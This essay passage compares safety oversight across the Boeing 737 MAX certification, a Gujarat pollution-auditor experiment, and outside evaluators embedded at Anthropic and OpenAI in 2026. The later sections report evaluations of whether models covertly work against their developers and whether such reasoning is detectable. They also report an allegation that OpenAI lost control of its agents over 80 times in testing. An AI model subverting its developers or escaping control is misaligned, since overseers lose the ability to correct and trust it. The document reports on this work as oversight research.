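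The FAA was in a similar position to someone reading a long system card. Boeing had described MCAS across several documents that went to separate groups of officials, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. Department of Transportation auditors later concluded that the FAA did not fully understand the MCAS assessments until after the first crash, although it and Boeing had followed the established process (AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* quotes their report).

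The FAA's dependence on Boeing for information seems to have done more damage than its dependence on Boeing for staff, though pressure on the staff helped to cut off the information. Boeing's delegates asked the right questions before the FAA did. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in June 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor data after a test flight. Their colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the delegates did not pass them on to the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but an FAA engineer who saw only the summary would probably have known less than the delegates did.

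### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off the stabiliser's electric power, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention switching off the stabiliser's power. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

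One crew did recover from the fault, as Boeing had said pilots could, but they needed a third pilot's help. In its safety case, Boeing assumed that any crew would recover. Lion Air's maintenance was also questionable, and its mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair turned out to show a different aircraft.

Boeing had also kept quiet about a broken safeguard, an alert that was supposed to light up when the MAX's two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on over 80 per cent of the fleet. With a delegate's consent, Boeing planned to wait until 2020 to fix the fault, and it drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. Boeing knew about the fault for 14 months before the first crash and went on delivering aircraft, whereas Anthropic did not know for eleven months that its biological filter was off for contractors.

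### Grounding, reform and prosecution

The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash, of a Lion Air flight, but instead issued a directive that reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser and did not mention MCAS. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA did not ground the aircraft until 13 March 2019, 135 days after the Lion Air crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

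The grounding lasted 20 months, cost Boeing around $20 billion and gave the FAA the leverage to reopen the design. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* explains that the agency brought in an independent team of safety and flight-test experts to evaluate the new MCAS. The FAA's own review treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority as separate safety issues, and Boeing had to deal with all of them before the aircraft could return to service. No published report gave anyone the power to keep the aircraft grounded, but that power protected nobody during the 135 days when the FAA chose not to use it. Foreign regulators with control over their own airspace acted first.

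Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to give the FAA their system safety assessments. The FAA must approve each delegate, and it cannot delegate findings on a critical new system until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Managers may not interfere with delegates, who can speak to FAA staff directly.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's pilot training officials about MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing settled for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and prosecutors suspended the charge for three years. The settlement included a criminal fine of $243.6 million, nearly 244 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the settlement's terms, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but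 a judge rejected the plea agreement. The Justice Department then agreed to drop the case in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he doubted that this served the public interest, and victims' families asked an appeals court to revive it. The only individual to stand trial was a former chief technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022.

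### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that factory workers had opened the panel during a repair and closed it without its four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the job.

The 2020 law mostly concerned the approval of designs, so a production mistake is weak evidence against it. But the FAA also depended on Boeing's records in the factory, and inspectors cannot find undocumented work by reading records. The investigators also blamed the FAA's audits, which had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how it documented removed parts. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, its managers' opportunities to retaliate against delegates.

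The FAA acted much faster this time, grounding 171 aircraft the next day. It then capped MAX production at 38 a month until October 2025.

### Does aviation's safety record vindicate delegation?

Defenders of delegation can cite one of the best safety records of any industry. By October 2019, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in more than ten years. Even the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* describes the FAA's record as excellent. The collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, involved an army helicopter and had little to do with certification.

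These figures are a strong argument against abolishing delegation, since a system that regularly approved dangerous aircraft could not have produced them. They are weaker evidence that the amount of delegation on the MAX was appropriate. Most of those flights were on designs that regulators had certified years earlier, and better pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also reduced crashes.

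The same figures show how quickly a bad aircraft design can become apparent. At the average rate, two fatal crashes would be expected only after at least 5 million flights. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service when the FAA grounded them. To reach 5 million flights, each would have had to make more than 12,500, or about 19 a day since the first one entered service, which is more than any airliner makes. Investigators also used flight recorder data to link both crashes to MCAS.

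### What AI lacks

Frontier AI has no comparable statistics, and nobody can wait for two catastrophes to see whether they have the same cause. It also has no equivalent of a type certificate. Under SB 53, a developer publishes its report and releases the model without asking permission. An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for information, much as the FAA depended on Boeing. If the evaluator finds the report unconvincing, it can say so but cannot withhold a certificate.

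A type certificate also applies to a fixed design, and the MAX shows what can happen when the safety assessment isn't updated after the design changes. AI developers modify their models and safeguards far more often than Boeing modifies an aircraft, so an approval would need clear rules about which changes require a new review.

Withdrawing an AI model would be technically easier than grounding a fleet if the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer could switch it off in minutes, though it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The obstacle is legal, because California has to persuade a judge to order changes at OpenAI, whereas the FAA grounded 171 aircraft on its own authority.

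## Factory pollution in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

Boeing paid the delegates who made safety findings for the FAA, but nobody can tell from the two MAX crashes how much that mattered, because there was no identical aircraft whose assessors worked for someone else. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) made this kind of comparison in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a study of 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They randomly chose about half of the factories, changed how those factories got their auditors, and left the rest under the existing system. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups afterwards probably came from the change.

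### Auditors who depended on the plants

In 1995 farmers took the state to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring yearly outside audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. The audits came on top of inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulated about 20,000 plants.

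Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its air and water, and send a report to the board. The court had included some safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and each of its teams could audit at most 15 plants a year. The board could strike off an auditor for filing false reports, and a plant that filed no audit risked closure.

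The price of an audit suggests that these safeguards failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors must have skipped measurements. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency could bring an auditor more business. Board officials trusted the reports so little that they reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits on the grounds that the board did not follow up on them, but lost.

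### The four changes

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and most of the plants made textiles. For 233 of them, the economists made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool instead of letting the plant pay. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the work and left a modest profit.
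- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The repeat measurements, called back-checks, showed how honest the auditors were. The engineers arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant with the same methods. Their colleges had no business to protect, because the rules barred them from auditing plants of this class.

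Near the end of the second year, the economists sent the same colleges to some of the plants under the old system. They did not warn these plants' auditors about the visits or give the results to the board, so the auditors had little reason to behave differently.

Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch between an auditor's reading and a back-check proves little. But an honest auditor's readings should be too high about as often as too low. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, which might explain part of any gap. That would not easily explain why so many readings fell just below the legal limit, or how auditors stayed in business on fees that did not cover the work.

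### What the back-checks found

The pattern was clearest for suspended particulate matter, or airborne dust, which has a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, but 59 per cent were over it in the back-checks. Auditors reported readings just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) for 73 per cent of plants, compared with 19 per cent in the back-checks. They also failed to report some very clean plants as clean, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one.

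| Share of readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, back-checks | New system, auditors | New system, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust, just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, just below the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| All pollutants, anywhere within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated the share of readings within the limit by about 29 percentage points. Under the new system, they overstated it by about 5 points, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. These figures are approximate because they come from adding up the study's statistical estimates. The dust readings show that some false reporting continued.

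In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system. This suggests that the new system changed how firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest people.

### The dirtiest plants cleaned up

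About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at 408 of the plants, including those that had never filed an audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). For the organic pollution that uses up oxygen in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. But the average back-check reading for this pollutant was 191, so a plant at that average could cut its pollution by that much and still be far over the limit.

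This helps to explain why pollution fell even though the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the reduction seems to have come from the most polluting fifth of readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, describes the result as a 28 per cent fall in air and water pollution. But the fall was almost entirely in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank by nearly half.

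The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The board's records show that it threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in under 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70 per cent where the reading was more than ten times the limit. About one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment.

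The economists infer that plants cleaned up because they expected the board to receive accurate audits and act on them. This is likely but not certain, since the penalty records concern the board's own inspections, and its officials had previously paid little attention to audits. The economists also tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though the benefits figure depends mostly on an assumed value for cleaner air and water.

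### Would paying the auditor differently have been enough?

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures, or accept a bribe from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, the threat of back-checks would have to outweigh the business that auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned at random still couldn't measure pollution properly if the fee didn't cover the laboratory tests.

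Some evidence hints at the separate effects of the reforms. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution and the bonus made them more honest. However, the bonus began for all of these auditors at the same time, so another change that season could have contributed. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after a surprise back-check there, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

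The extra money alone is unlikely to explain the difference in reporting. A firm working under both systems had the same finances whichever kind of plant it audited, yet it reported differently under each.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved a reform in 2012, but a court had created the audits, so a court also had to approve the changes. They took effect in early 2015. Software now picks the auditor at random, and the plant pays a fixed price.

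The plan also included back-checks by academic experts, but 3ie found that the board had not introduced them by 2019. Officials read the audit reports instead. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspected that the reason was a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Gujarat therefore adopted a weaker version of the package the economists had tested, without the part that could reveal a false reading.

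India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined audit reports on 26 large plants from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on Gujarat's air pollution, describes readings in the audit reports that did not match those from the board's inspections or from automatic monitors. Only six reports estimated the plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not questioned the omissions. The measurements may come from different days, so the mismatches do not prove that auditors lied. But without back-checks, the board could not tell dishonesty from ordinary variation. The reports were not public, so nobody else could notice the mismatches.

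The board also had fewer staff to follow up. The state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, although the total number of permits the board had issued grew to three and a half times its 2008 level by 2020.

The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on similar schemes but kept letting plants certify their own compliance. In August 2025 the national environment ministry issued rules for environmental audits across India that provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. It is unclear whether there will be enough competent and independent auditors.

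### More inspections, little more compliance

The same economists ran another experiment alongside the one on auditors, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the rate at which the regulator's own staff inspected some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. An early version of the paper shows that the regulator cited these plants for violations more than twice as often as the others. Yet these plants complied only slightly more than the others did.

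The extra inspections were less likely than ordinary ones to target the extreme polluters, which receive most of the regulator's penalties. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they inspected half of them less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Officials still had poor information about which plants polluted, so better measurements would have helped them choose.

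Random checks worked on auditors but had little effect on plants. An auditor who doesn't know which readings someone will repeat has to be careful with all of them. A plant slightly over the limit has much less reason to worry about a random inspection, because the board will probably do little more than send a letter. Regulators may therefore do best to assign auditors and back-checks at random but let experienced inspectors decide where to look for serious problems.

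Some of these economists have since tested the effect of publication too. In neighbouring Maharashtra, the regulator measures emissions from large plants and publishes a rating of one to five stars. Early results, according to J-PAL, suggest that a public rating makes the regulator more likely to send a plant a legally actionable notice. Publication may put pressure on officials as well as polluters, at least when the officials took the measurements themselves.

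### From 473 plants to a few AI developers

The finding that the same audit firm reports different results under different terms could easily apply to AI, where developers usually choose their own outside evaluators. The method of catching false results is harder to transfer. An engineer can repeat a dust reading and compare both readings with a legal limit. Someone could also rerun an AI developer's tests, perhaps more reliably than a pollution reading, if the developer kept the exact version of the model and the safeguards. But nobody can check a judgement that catastrophic risk is "low" by repeating a measurement.

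The economists also had hundreds of pairs of readings, enough to see that auditors' figures clustered suspiciously below the limit. A single figure just under a threshold, such as the speed-up of 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic, is not evidence of manipulation, because true values sometimes fall there too.

Random checks are also less of a threat to an audit team with few clients. Suppose each audit has an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check. A team with 15 clients then has about a 3.5 per cent chance (0.8<sup>15</sup>) of avoiding back-checks altogether, compared with about 51 per cent (0.8<sup>3</sup>) for a team with three.

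Random assignment needs a good supply of auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it had plants for, but Brundage and colleagues consider the shortage of qualified AI auditors an urgent problem. An AI auditor may also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggested that assignments might need to last longer than a year in complex fields such as finance, where an auditor has to learn a client's books. They thought auditors might guard their reputations more carefully in a market with only a few firms, but added that recent American experience showed this was not enough without oversight.

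Even an honest AI audit might not change much if nobody acted on it. Gujarat's board could have a plant's electricity cut off, and the plants most likely to face that penalty were the ones that reduced their pollution. California's officials would have to go to court to stop a developer. They could more easily copy Gujarat's back-checks. With so few developers, a second team could repeat part of every audit instead of checking a random fifth of them, though it would need the same scarce experts.

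## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both invited outside evaluators to work with their staff and internal records. No court had required this, unlike the audits of Gujarat's factories. The companies chose the evaluators and negotiated with them over access and publication.

### The pledges of September 2026

Until then, a developer could usually decide what an outside tester published. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails) and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, which METR disclosed at the top of the post.

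On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

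Six days later Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would observe models during training, follow release decisions, question employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. But Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

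### The dispute over publication

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have employees observe the embedded teams at work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Both could make the checks worse, because staff may speak less freely with a colleague observing them, and an exclusivity rule would make evaluators, who are already scarce, harder to find.

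The fear is reasonable. To judge whether training has taught a model to hide its misbehaviour, an evaluator needs to know how the developer trained it, and a competitor would value the same information. Reuters saw a contract of a kind the laboratories already use with some evaluation firms. It can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the laboratory's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but in a safety evaluation the confidential information may be the finding itself.

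Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position in some of the talks had softened by 8 October.

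Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in September, in a public letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The outside report on the July attack on Hugging Face shows how a company can influence a report without having a veto over it. METR wrote it with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, after examining OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they stood by their findings and that, apart from the redactions, the report left out nothing important to their conclusions.

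METR and Redwood also acknowledged that if the report went badly for OpenAI, developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and said this risk had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. A right to publish doesn't remove that pressure, because the company can still decline to invite the evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

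### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

All three gave their accounts on X on 8 October. Korbak's post appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI told him only orally, and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang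 warned that anyone still at OpenAI who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

OpenAI denies this. It says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and did not lose their jobs for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. OpenAI's security officers asked to see their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear.

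Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution about private conversations. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other OpenAI employees from talking to outside evaluators, since they know colleagues lost their jobs after such contact and may not know what contact was permitted.

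The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 do not cover disclosures to an outside evaluator, even one the company has invited in.

### METR's six researchers at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the models' internal design).

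Anthropic cannot veto what METR finds about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly as long as METR doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, which describes the eleven-month failure of the biological filter. This is the most concrete safety lapse Anthropic has disclosed, and SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

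Keeping model architecture from METR serves a commercial purpose, but it also limits what METR can learn about safety. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had raised concerns at the company about new architectures that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. If Anthropic adopted such an architecture, METR could still measure how readable the model's reasoning was, but it might not be able to tell why readability had changed or whether the next model would be worse.

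### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. The assessors are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of employee-level access, which he understands Altman to have promised in September. Assessors receive what OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs, such as versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

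Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An outsider could confirm or reject these claims, unlike a bare "low risk". Checking the third requires OpenAI's logs. That claim may be hard to defend if the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times, as California alleges, although those incidents occurred in testing.

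Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

This protects OpenAI against rumours and honest misunderstandings. It also gives the company some control over employee warnings that nobody can document, which are often the ones an evaluator most needs. Boeing's engineers knew things about MCAS that were missing from the summary the FAA received. But a formal attestation puts the company's name to a specific statement, and SB 53's ban could apply if that statement is false and concerns catastrophic risk.

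METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It will have access to saved versions of the model, records of its actions and the output of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and it fits the definition of an outside check poorly.

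| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval |
| Anthropic's second tier | More internal information | No approval needed | Evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | Close to that of a risk-assessment employee | No approval needed | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge publicly |
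| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, data, records and staff | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

### METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration

The most substantial result so far came from a separate, earlier arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published its findings on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

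METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and received figures on training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, along with staff surveys and forecasts for future models. It also saw test results for unreleased models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR therefore mostly analysed Anthropic's own measurements and could not rerun the tests whenever it had doubts.

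Its main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast the index scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its central estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, METR could not tell from the index alone whether Anthropic had doubled its pace.

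Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. At the low end, AI research at Anthropic would hardly have sped up. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A company could choose an analysis that made its progress look slow or fast, so it matters that METR published the whole range.

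METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

Employees gave far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, they said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if half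 of a project's time went to work that AI makes 12 times faster and half to waiting for a model to train, the project would now take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its former time. It would run about 1.85 times as fast, even if every poll answer was accurate.

Most of the METR team members who worked on the assessment accepted the estimate of about two, but METR reported considerable uncertainty and disagreement within the team. The figure might be too high because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It might be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

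Someone with only the public models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz had not found the argument for an unchanged pace convincing, but he accepts that only the unreleased models rule it out. Inside access clearly helped here. An outside party used nonpublic data to estimate something important about a company's internal work, and published the estimate with an error range.

### Taking METR's word for it

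However, readers cannot follow METR's reasoning very far. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the one it later accepted for the embedded team. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the parts removed, which leaves the public with the least evidence on the question METR was least sure about.

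Anthropic told METR that the details could help other developers go faster, the same reason its co-founder Sam McCandlish gave publicly. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such important questions. Researchers at both organisations found that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so another expert who saw it might reach a different estimate. In Gujarat, an engineer could repeat the auditor's measurement. A second evaluator with the same access could do something similar at Anthropic without publishing the secrets, but Anthropic would have to agree to admit that evaluator.

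Readers therefore now have to place in METR some of the trust they once had to place in Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR does not sell Claude and risks its reputation if it gets the answer wrong. A few days later, Anthropic declared in its own filing that its doubling threshold had been met, which makes it unlikely that METR had greatly exaggerated. But the filing came from the company METR was checking, so it only weakly confirms the exact figure.

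### Who pays, and for how many people

METR, which takes no payment from developers, is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur*. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR uses free model access from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing a developer's goodwill would therefore also hurt METR's other work, though METR evaluates some models without their developers' involvement.

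Faculty has a more obvious conflict of interest, because Anthropic will pay Faculty's parent company, Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment supports this view, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when a central pool paid them and the plants could not choose them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. That much money could relieve the shortage of evaluators but also leave many of them dependent on one customer.

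Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses would still have reason to stay on good terms with it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, among other things, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, and the power to choose auditors was one of the main advantages Gujarat's factories had over theirs.

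Staffing may limit the checks more than money does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of them, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He would still rather have the arrangement than not, and others in the article were enthusiastic.

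Aviation gives some support to his worry, since the small FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegates missed the redesign of MCAS. Apollo's six people at OpenAI will do two person-years of work over four months, nearly four times what METR put into the acceleration study. But they have four claims to assess, at least two of which concern everything the models did during training or internal use.

### How much assurance this gives

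Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much an auditor still has to take on trust. At the first level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information the company supplies. At the second, the auditor gets more non-public information and examines the organisation as well as its models. They see this level as the near-term goal for the leading developers. The third requires deeper access. At the fourth, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

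METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol belongs at the first level at best. METR could send the model requests and read its replies and reasoning, which is close to black-box access, and OpenAI had to approve the result. Such access may be enough for a minor update to a familiar model, but not for checking how a company uses a model internally.

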